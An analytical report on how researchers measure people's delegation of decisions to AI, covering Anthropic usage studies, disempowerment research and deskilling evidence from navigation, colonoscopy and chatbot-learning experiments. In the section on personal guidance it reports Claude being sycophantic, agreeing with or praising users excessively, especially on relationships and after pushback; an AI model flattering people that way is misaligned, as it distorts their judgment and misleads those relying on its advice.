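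In the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Index, Claude Code, an agent mainly for programming, scored 0.37 points higher for autonomy than ordinary chat and Cowork (another Anthropic agent) taken together. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more to Claude Code when producing the same kind of output, and the rest because they used it for different things. To produce a blog post, a typical chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session took a single human prompt. Better models explain only part of the gap, which was still 0.26 points among sessions that used Claude's Sonnet models.

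A difference of 0.37 points is hard to interpret because it could mean that 37% of sessions were one level higher, or that about 9% went from the bottom of the scale to the top. The score also does not show how often a person approved the agent's actions before it took them. A single prompt may contain pages of detailed instructions or just a title.

The figures in these reports don't form a single trend from January 2025 to June 2026, because the early ones count types of collaboration in week-long samples of chats, while the June ones average a rating over continuously sampled sessions and combine chat with Cowork. People have also moved coding work from chat to Claude Code, and figures for chat alone can miss the effect of such a move. In an invented example, 60 of 100 tasks in chat are collaborative and 40 are automated. Then 15 of the collaborative tasks and 10 of the automated ones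 move to an agent that automates them all. In chat, 45 of the remaining 75 tasks are collaborative, which is still 60%, but the collaborative share across both products has fallen from 60% to 45%.

### How much is at stake

Shao and colleagues studied 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026 to find out what work people bring to Claude and how much control they keep. The sample excludes Claude Code and Cowork. The labelling model assessed how hard the outcome of each task would be to undo, who would see it, and how much harm a mistake could do. It then put the conversation in one of four tiers, or in none if there was no task with clear stakes.

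| Tier | Example | Share of conversations with a task | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% | 13% |
| Operational | An update to internal documentation | 24% | 16% |
| Consequential | A client email that needs careful wording | 44% | 29% |
| High-stakes | A filing with a regulator | 12% | 8% |
| No task with clear stakes | Casual chat, simple questions | – | 34% |

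The paper's headline figure is that 56% of assessable conversations are consequential or higher. But "assessable" excludes the 34% of conversations without a task, so the share of all conversations is 0.56 × 0.66, or about 37%. A separate check of every conversation in the same study supports this correction. It found high-stakes tasks in 7.8% of them, close to the 8% in the last column. Anthropic's summary of the study omits this distinction and says that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks. It also counts bringing a task to Claude as delegating it, although someone may ask for comments on a contract and then ignore them.

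To compare subjects, Shao and colleagues calculate a Task Criticality Index, the average tier when ephemeral counts as 0, operational as 1, consequential as 2 and high-stakes as 3. For all conversations with a task, the shares above give

(0 × 0.20) + (1 × 0.24) + (2 × 0.44) + (3 × 0.12) = 1.48

Legal and financial guidance scores highest, at 2.14, and about 24% of its conversations are high-stakes. Business support scores 1.75, career support 1.70, software development 1.37, creative writing and similar content 1.25, personal health and lifestyle 1.19, and coursework 1.06.

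The low score for health shows that the index suits office work better than private life. It rates a task as more critical when more people will see the result, so a decision that affects only the person asking tends to score lower, however much it matters to them. The instructions also exclude "pure Q&A with no deliverable". Someone who asks whether a chest pain can wait until Monday wants an answer rather than a document, so the model may have put such conversations among the 34% with no clear stakes.

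### How much control people keep

To measure control, the study uses the Human Agency Scale, which some of the same researchers had introduced a year earlier. At level 1, the AI handles the task alone, and at level 2 it needs minimal human input. Level 3 is an equal partnership. At level 4, the human leads and the AI assists, and at level 5 the AI can't function without continuous human involvement. Level 4 accounted for 72% of conversations, levels 1 and 2 together for 18.2%, and levels 3 and 5 for the remaining 10% or so.

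The scale measures who contributes to the task rather than who makes the choice, so these figures don't establish that people keep most decisions for themselves. The labelling instructions define level 4 as a case where the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". A person who describes two flats in detail and asks which to rent has supplied essential input, so the conversation fits level 4 even if the person then rents whichever flat Claude names.

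The results for particular tasks show the same problem. Levels 1 and 2 made up 53.3% of conversations about converting documents to another format and 58.7% of those about making presentation slides, but only 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance. Converting a file involves almost no decisions the user would care about. In a medical conversation, the user has to describe symptoms and answer questions, which counts as human involvement, but Claude may supply the judgment about what to do. A count of delegated decisions could easily rank these tasks in the opposite order.

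How people treat Claude's output is better evidence of who decides. The study sorts conversations by what the user mainly did with the output: use it unchanged, ask for explanations, adapt it, criticise it and request changes, or reject it. Users took the output unchanged in 21% of ephemeral tasks but only 13% of high-stakes ones. In every tier, they most often adapted it, doing so in 46% of ephemeral tasks, 60% of consequential ones and 52% of high-stakes ones. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones. People seem to take more care when a mistake would have worse consequences.

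But the pattern partly reversed between the consequential and high-stakes tiers, where adapting became less common and asking for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. Someone who asks what a contract clause means may be checking it carefully, or may not know enough to change it and accept it once the explanation sounds reasonable.

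High-stakes tasks make up about 8% of all conversations, and high-stakes tasks in which people used the output unchanged make up about 1%. That second share would be about 2.7% if everyone who only asked for explanations also accepted the output unchanged. It could also be below 1%, because people may edit a text after leaving the chat, as Shao and colleagues note. In addition, the model labeled output as used unchanged when someone appeared to use it and asked nothing further, which could include people who closed the window and never used it.

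Users also push back. The study found some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, in 49.7% of conversations. In 78.7% of those, the user actively tried to fix the problem, for example by correcting Claude or supplying missing information. The others mostly changed the subject or told Claude to fix it. This is some evidence that people notice errors, but it covers only errors that left a trace in the conversation. If a user believed a wrong answer, the labelling model might not detect any friction.

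### Asking what to do

Most of this work has little to do with everyday choices in private life. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) studies those choices directly. It started from a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and counted only those in which people asked what they themselves should do, for example "Should I…?" It excluded requests for facts or general opinions, so its category is much narrower than OpenAI's "asking".

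Anthropic reduced its original sample of one million conversations to one per user, which left about 639,000. Of these, 37,657, or about 6%, sought guidance. Someone who talks to Claude ten times a day therefore counts no more than someone who does so once a month. The share of users who ever ask for guidance must be higher than 6%, because one conversation per person will miss many of those who ask only occasionally.

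Health and wellness made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. In 22%, people mentioned that they had also sought support from other sources, such as family, friends or professionals. People in the other 78% may have done so without mentioning it.

A chatbot may also go along with what people already plan to do, as in Maier and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic checked guidance conversations for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising people excessively instead of challenging them. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when people pushed back against Claude's answers and 9% when they did not. When Claude is sycophantic, its recommendation may match the person's choice without having caused it.

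### When a chatbot could replace someone's judgment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for more worrying cases. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead the person into thinking the forest is scrubland. It could pressure someone who knows the facts into putting economic needs above the environment. Or a person in a hurry could ask it to write a public comment, which might not express what the person believes.

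Conversations rarely reveal what someone's real values are, so the study mostly measures the potential for each of these outcomes:

- Reality distortion potential means that the AI could give the person false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
- Value judgment distortion potential means that the person leaves moral judgments to the AI, such as whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential means that the person leaves decisions or actions that involve their values to the AI, such as what to write to a partner.

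The last two are close to delegation as this report defines it. The first is different, because a person can be badly misinformed and still make every choice alone.

A conversation can have the potential for harm without causing any. Sharma and colleagues compare such a conversation to a visit to the doctor, who controls access to medicines and largely shapes what patients understand about their own health. The doctor could misuse that position, but a patient who defers to a good doctor loses nothing they value. Similarly, someone who lets Claude write a difficult message may get one that expresses exactly what they meant.

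Another Claude model rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe types, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about healthcare, but in less than 1% of those about software. Software accounts for about 40% of all conversations, so its low rate pulls down the overall average and hides the higher rates in other subjects.

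Rates this small are sensitive to labelling errors. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. In the study's checks, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that measure treats "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. The study probably also missed some severe conversations, because an initial filter discarded just over 10% of the conversations rated moderate or severe.

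Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had turned into real distortion. They found people acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that didn't fit the person's values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably minimums, because people who regret following advice have little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

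Among conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those that the study flagged as having moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than average. One explanation is that people enjoy agreement and clear instructions at the time, whatever the later effects. Another, which Sharma and colleagues also consider, is that many people do want to defer. The ratings can't show which is right because people gave them before most of the consequences. They also come only from the users who chose to give feedback. In that group, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether behaviour changed or different people began leaving ratings.

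### What happens outside the chat

As with questions about health, people usually make the decision after the conversation ends, so Luettgau and colleagues had to contact people again to learn what they did with GPT-4o's advice. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts don't show how people acted on Claude's guidance, whether it changed anyone's mind, or who they would have asked instead.

The records sometimes show part of what a user would have chosen without the AI's advice. For example, a user might write "I'm leaning towards the cheaper flat" before seeing the advice. Researchers could find such conversations and label whether the user favoured a different option by the end. This would give a rough switch rate without an experiment, but only for people who state a preference and stay long enough to revise it.

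Records of AI conversations leave out the choices people made without AI, and no question used to label the conversations can recover them. If one person asks a chatbot about two of the ten purchases they make in a week, and another asks about two of fifty, the chatbot's company sees two questions from each, although the first person consulted the chatbot on 20% of purchases and the second on 4%. If both ask four questions in a week the next year, the company can't tell whether they now consult the chatbot on a larger share of their purchases or just buy more. It also can't see what they ask a competitor's chatbot.

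Figures from one company are also a poor guide to another. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, and contrast this with an earlier finding of 33% for work-related Claude conversations. The two figures count somewhat different things, but a measure that depends on the mix of tasks, such as the directive share, would probably differ between the two chatbots even if people treated each task the same way.

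Following up with users would fill some of these gaps, and Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance. It has already linked survey answers to usage records for about 9,700 people, with up to 20 sessions from each, but the survey questions were about their work rather than what they did with Claude's advice. Researchers could use a similar survey to ask people what they decided and which other choices they made that week without AI. The results would still describe a narrow group. Only 12% of people in the linked sample were women, and about 30% of the survey's respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

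## Do people lose skills they hand to algorithms?

Records of AI conversations don't show what people could still do without the chatbot. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), usage data mostly capture people applying skills they already have. Controlled experiments can show whether people are forming new skills, but only on a small scale. The paper argues that the usual methods would not detect it if AI were eroding learning across society, but does not argue that this is already happening.

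### Losing a skill, never learning it and not using it

Drivers whose phones die in a city may get lost for different reasons. One used to navigate well and no longer can, which is deskilling. Another learned to drive with an app and never had the skill. A third still has the skill but stopped watching the streets while the app gave directions. All three might do equally badly for the first ten minutes, so a single test without the tool can't distinguish them.

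| Explanation | Test it needs | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The person lost the skill | Measure users without the tool before and after a period of use, alongside people who never had it | Users decline more than the others and stay worse after the tool is gone |
| The person never learned it | Assign beginners at random to learn with or without the tool, then test everyone without it | Those who learned with the tool do worse |
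| The person has it but isn't using it | Test again after some time without the tool, or reward good performance | Performance soon recovers |

The first of these is the withdrawal test, and it depends on the comparison group. Suppose doctors at one hospital find a disease in 30% of patients before the hospital introduces AI, and in 24% a year later when the AI is switched off. At a hospital without AI, the rate falls from 30% to 27% over the same year, perhaps because younger patients are coming in. The change to attribute to AI is then

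(24 − 30) − (27 − 30) = −3 percentage points,

which is half of what the first hospital's figures suggest. Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect rests on a similar comparison.

### Navigation apps and sense of direction

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers aged 19 to 35 in virtual mazes, without GPS. In one maze, 12 paths led out from a centre surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and pyramids. The paths appeared in pairs, and participants had to learn which path in each pair held an object. They could learn where the object was in relation to the landmarks, or memorise a response such as going left on seeing the pyramids. The researchers then showed the paths in new pairs, so that memorised responses failed.

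People with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on the first trial with new pairs and drew poorer maps of a second maze. Both correlations were −0.22, so GPS use accounted for about 5% of the variation in each score.

About three years later, 13 of the 50 drivers came back. Those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined most on the second trial with new pairs (a correlation of −0.68) and in map drawing (−0.52). The first trial showed no such pattern (0.05), although it had in the full sample. Of the 22 correlations between GPS use and changes in maze performance, 7 were statistically significant. With 13 people, a few unusual drivers could produce or hide a result.

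Poor navigators may use GPS more, which would create the same correlations without any loss of skill. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this because people with more GPS experience did not rate their own sense of direction lower. That argument works only if people can judge their own ability, and in this study they mostly couldn't. In the first maze, people who rated themselves higher did worse on the trials with new pairs, and in the second, the ratings were unrelated to any result. So someone could navigate badly, use GPS because of it, and still give themselves an average rating.

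*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and combined the results of 18. GPS use correlated at −0.25 with people's self-rated sense of direction and at −0.18 with their knowledge of an environment. For wayfinding (choosing and following a route), the correlation was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.41, so the relationship could be moderately negative, moderately positive or absent. The reviewers judged that 69% of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias.

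The results for knowledge of an environment also depended on the method. All five studies that asked people about their GPS habits found that heavier users knew their surroundings less well. Of the six experiments that gave some people GPS, two found that it made their knowledge worse, two found that it improved at least part of it, and two found no difference. Poor navigators choosing to use GPS more could explain this pattern, and PsyPost quotes the reviewers as suggesting that they do. Most of these experiments tested what people had learned about a place while using GPS. Someone who remembers little about a route after following an app may still be as good as ever at learning routes without it.

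Two studies that tested navigation objectively found no loss of skill. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, tested 822 people in the United States with a mobile game whose scores predict real-world wayfinding, and found no significant link with reliance on GPS. A sample of that size would usually detect a correlation as small as 0.1. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, older drivers who depended more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on navigation tests. Confidence may therefore influence GPS use more than ability does. But these drivers had probably developed their skills before GPS was common, so the study can't show what happens to people who have used it since they learned to drive.

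### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without AI in the three months afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

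The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and much else changed over the same period. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took. The patients were also slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The fall in the detection rate remained after adjusting for age and sex.

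Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. After an unusually good three months, a more ordinary three months is likely even if nobody's skill changes. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063.

The results of examinations done with AI are another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than they found without it but less than before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors' unaided work had got worse. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the extra workload or a change in patients lowered detection with or without AI, and AI made up for part of the drop.

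Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using AI on other days and may have formed a habit of waiting for its marks. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on. A doctor with that habit might recover soon after the software was permanently removed.

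*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. In Norway, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a cruder measure that doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

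| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would fit both studies, but this study could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and 17 months of practice between the first and last phases could have hidden some loss. Again, no group worked without AI throughout.

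Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. An editorial about that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal". Budzyń and colleagues, replying to letters about their Polish study, describe it as hypothesis-generating and ask for trials with proper control conditions.

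The little evidence on beginners suggests that training with AI helps them. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on their own than doctors who trained conventionally. But they compared only six doctors, using past records, so the two groups may have differed in talent or teaching. Beginners could still be at greater risk than experienced people, because they may never develop the habit of searching without help.

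### Learning with a chatbot

Chatbots are easier to test because researchers can assign people at random to use one and then take it away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems, which they could answer or skip.

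| Experiment | Solved, after having AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after having AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first version of the experiment exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who couldn't solve basic fractions, but weak participants who had the chatbot could pass this check by copying its answers. The improved version tested everyone before the chatbot appeared, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in how often people skipped problems was not.

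Participants are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in a 15-minute session. Those who had used AI had missed some practice, and they were also less willing to try. In each experiment, the difference between groups in skipped problems was about half as large as the difference in correct answers, so up to half of the apparent loss of ability may have come from people giving up. Participants received the same pay whatever they answered, and might have persisted longer in an exam. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot, so they can't say whether the effect would last until the next day.

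Scores also varied with how people used the chatbot. In the improved fractions experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had scored similarly beforehand, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated.

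Experiments in which researchers control the kind of help people get avoid this problem. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), which Liu and colleagues review, Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The students later did worse without it. A second version of the tutor, designed to guide students through problems, reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

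To study how people learn at work, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half could use a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. In early trials, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers changed platforms and checked screen recordings.

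The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. Nobody had known Trio beforehand, so the gap reflects learning that never happened rather than skills that people lost. Shen and Tamkin also sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

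| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

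These groups are tiny and self-selected, so the exact scores mean little. But the first and last rows show why counting delegated tasks is a poor way to track learning. Both groups had the chatbot write the code, and a log of finished work would look much the same for each.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), an MIT study, is more famous than these experiments but offers weaker evidence about skills. It recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), those using ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. These results are unsurprising if ChatGPT wrote much of the text, and they don't show that the participants had become worse writers.

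Only the last session, in which ChatGPT users had to write without it, comes close to a withdrawal test. They remained less engaged, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 participants were left by then. Kosmyna and colleagues call the effect "cognitive debt", which suggests lasting harm, but the group was too small to establish that. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) also argues for a more conservative interpretation.

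Larger studies have to rely on records of what people did by choice. *PAUSE* describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a teaching program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI can easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised questions about what they had retained. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers on a practice site that doesn't enforce limits on AI. For most users, a practice style that the paper links to AI was associated with slower improvement. Among newer users who reached a major contest that bans AI, a greater shift towards that style was associated with better results there. The contest admits only people who have become good, so these users may be the ones who used AI to practise more rather than less.

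### Which losses matter

People have always lost some skills when tools made them unnecessary. Sharma and colleagues write that "deskilling is not necessarily disempowering" and give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values. By this standard, people lose much more when they can no longer work out what they want to tell their partner than when they can no longer read a paper map.

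This standard is too narrow when the tool can fail. A driver without a signal can ask for directions and arrive late, but a doctor whose software is down may miss a growth that becomes cancer. The patient is worse off even if the doctor's values and view of the world are sound. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) say some declines in unaided performance may be harmless, because doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination. They still want hospitals to schedule regular practice with the AI off and to track results with and without it separately.

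How much such a loss costs depends on how often the tool is missing. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that this gain comes on top of the original 28.4%, making 36.5% with AI, and that detection without AI really did fall to 22.4%. The hospital finds adenomas in more patients overall only if it uses AI in more than

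(28.4 − 22.4) / (36.5 − 22.4) = 43%

of examinations. If the 8.1 points come on top of the reduced rate instead, detection with AI is 30.5% and the threshold rises to 74%. A hospital that uses AI almost all the time could therefore accept some deskilling and still do better by its patients, while one that uses it every other day might not.

People also need skills to notice when a tool that seems to be working is wrong. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the groups with and without AI differed most on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how. If AI writes more of the code and people mostly check it, they need to know how to debug more than they need to remember commands, which they can look up.

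In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their ability to control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. A test of hand-flying alone would have missed these weaknesses, which matter most when the automation misleads the crew. Budzyń and colleagues cite other research in which heavy automation did weaken pilots' manual skills, so hand-flying can decline too.

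Some skills matter because people need them to learn others. Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra, even though a calculator can do the fractions. An adult who forgets the method after leaving school loses much less. The same tool can therefore harm a trainee but not an experienced worker, even if both hand over the same task.

Skill loss also distorts counts of overreliance, because they include only mistakes that people would have avoided on their own. Suppose a programmer accepts ten wrong answers from an AI but could have caught all ten errors. That counts as ten cases of overreliance. If the programmer's skills decline until they could catch only two of the errors, accepting all ten wrong answers counts as only two cases, and the programmer would appear to be relying on the AI more sensibly.

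## Can people say how many decisions they make, and who made them?

A delegation share is the number of decisions people hand over divided by all the decisions they make, so calculating it requires a total. Popular books and websites often put that total at 35,000 a day. According to the blog post *Do we really make 35,000 ‘remotely conscious’ decisions per day?* (2022), a popular book from 2022 gives the number without a reference, and a 2018 article in *Psychology Today* links to *35,000 Decisions* (Hoomans, 2015) as the source. Hoomans, who teaches management, credits "various internet sources" and a 2013 book by Sahakian and Labuzetta, but doesn't explain how anyone counted the decisions. He admits that the number may sound absurd, but defends it by citing a figure of 226.7 decisions a day about food alone.

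Fisher College of Business' *Staff Leadership Book Pick of the Month* later repeated the 35,000 figure and listed Hoomans, the 2013 book and the food study as references. These citations make the figure look better supported than it is, since there is no known count behind it. When Ho (2016) asked for evidence on Skeptics, a website for checking popular claims, nobody posted an answer.

Someone who sleeps eight hours would have to make a decision every 1.6 waking seconds to reach 35,000 a day. That is possible only if things like each typed word count as decisions, as one commenter on Ho's question argued. Another commenter pointed to a British survey that put the total at 27 a day.

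### Counting a meal in pieces

The food figure does come from a study, by Wansink and Sobal (2007), as the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The myth of 200 daily food decisions* explains. They asked 154 people how many decisions they made a day about eating and drinking, and the average answer was 14.4. They then asked how many decisions people made about when, what, how much, where and with whom they ate at a typical meal, and multiplied the answers by the number of meals, snacks and drinks each person had in a day. Someone who reported three decisions of each kind per meal, for example, would be counted as making 15 per meal and 45 over three meals, before any snacks. This method gave an average of 226.7, and Wansink and Sobal took the difference of 212.3 as a sign of "mindless" decisions.

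Claassen, Mata and Hertwig reject this interpretation in *The (mis-)measurement of food decisions* (2025). People give higher estimates when a question divides something into parts, which psychologists call the subadditivity effect. The detailed questions reminded people of things they had not thought of as decisions, but that doesn't show they had made those choices unconsciously. Journals have retracted 18 of Wansink's papers, but not the one criticized here, and the critics object to its method rather than alleging misconduct.

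Any total depends on how finely researchers divide each choice, so a better questionnaire would not produce a true total either. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Beyond the 200 Food Decisions Myth*, Claassen points out that eating a sandwich can be one decision or many, including whether to make or buy it, which bread and filling to use, and where to eat it.

Any estimate of the share of decisions that people hand to AI has the same problem. If an app picks someone's dinner and that counts as one decision, the app has made 7% of the day's food decisions under the first count (1 of 14.4) and 0.4% under the second (1 of 226.7).

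Claassen recommends fixing the setting, the unit, the period and the decision-maker before counting. For example, a researcher could ask how often people took the app's first suggestion when they ordered dinner online last month. Receipts would show the total number of orders, so nobody would have to estimate it. The result would cover only online dinner orders, but other researchers could repeat the count a year later and get a comparable figure.

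### Remembered use and recorded use

Even when the unit is clear, people remember poorly how much they use technology. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that compared people's reports of their digital media use, mostly on phones, with automatic logs. Across 66 comparisons, the correlation was 0.38, so the reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use.

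Averages were unreliable too. In only 3 of 49 comparisons did a group's average report come within 5% of its average logged use. The reported average was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so pollsters can't correct the answers by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Logs also have faults, for example they can count apps running in the background, but Parry and colleagues still consider them the better measure.

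The way researchers ask also affects people's estimates. In *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, 319 students estimated their time on each of four apps. Their estimates added up to 146 minutes a day, compared with 102 in the logs. Asking about the apps one by one may have inflated the total, much as it did with food.

People may report their use more accurately when asked about a recent period. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, an app recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use among 495 adolescents. Their reports just after the tracking averaged 1.63 hours, while their reports for the past year averaged 1.44. The lower figure for the past year could partly reflect a real change in use, and averages can match even when individuals make large errors.

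Delegated decisions are harder to report than minutes of use, because a person has to remember the choice, know that software influenced it, and judge what they would have chosen without it.

### Choices people don't know an algorithm made

Many people have used a ranked feed without knowing that an algorithm was selecting the posts. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users, all but one of whom used the site daily. The researchers asked, among other things, whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in their feed, and concluded from the answers that 25 of the 40 (62.5%) didn't know that Facebook filtered the feed. These people thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Some participants assumed that friends had chosen to hide posts from them.

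If a survey had asked these users who decided what they saw, they would have attributed the algorithm's choices to themselves or their friends. Of the 15 people who knew about the filtering, 12 had noticed that some friends' posts appeared much more often than others'.

The 62.5% is not an estimate for all Facebook users, because the participants came from around one town in Illinois, although the researchers matched them roughly to the US population by age, gender, race and income. Social Science Space dates the interviews to 2013 and describes the 62.5% as unaware or uncertain. In a larger Pew Research Center survey described by Meyer (2018), 53% of American adults on Facebook said they did not understand well why their feed included some posts and not others. Pew asked a different question, because someone can know that an algorithm ranks the posts without understanding how. Awareness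 may well have grown since both studies.

People who know about an algorithm may also attribute too much of a decision to it. *More than half of adults have blamed an algorithm* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey about decisions people regretted. Asking only about regrets biases the answers, since people may blame the software when a film is bad and credit their own taste when it is good. A fairer survey would also ask about choices that turned out well.

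### Asking people at random moments

Experience sampling relies less on memory because researchers send people short questions on their phones at random moments, such as "What are you deciding now?" and "What has helped you so far?" Follow-up questions could cover whether an app or AI suggested an option, whether the person already had one in mind, and whether they compared it with anything else. The answers would help distinguish delegating a decision from merely using a tool. In social media research, a study listed on the research-endorsement site Plaudit found that such reports predicted other outcomes about as well as digital traces did, so they can be useful even if people get the exact number of minutes wrong.

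Random prompts are more likely to catch slow decisions than fast ones. Suppose someone spends 30 minutes choosing a hotel on their own and another 30 minutes making 60 quick choices from recommended lists. Prompts would catch the two activities equally often, although 60 of the 61 choices came from the lists. Researchers could instead ask people to list every choice they made in the past 15 minutes, which would still rely on memory, but only over a short period.

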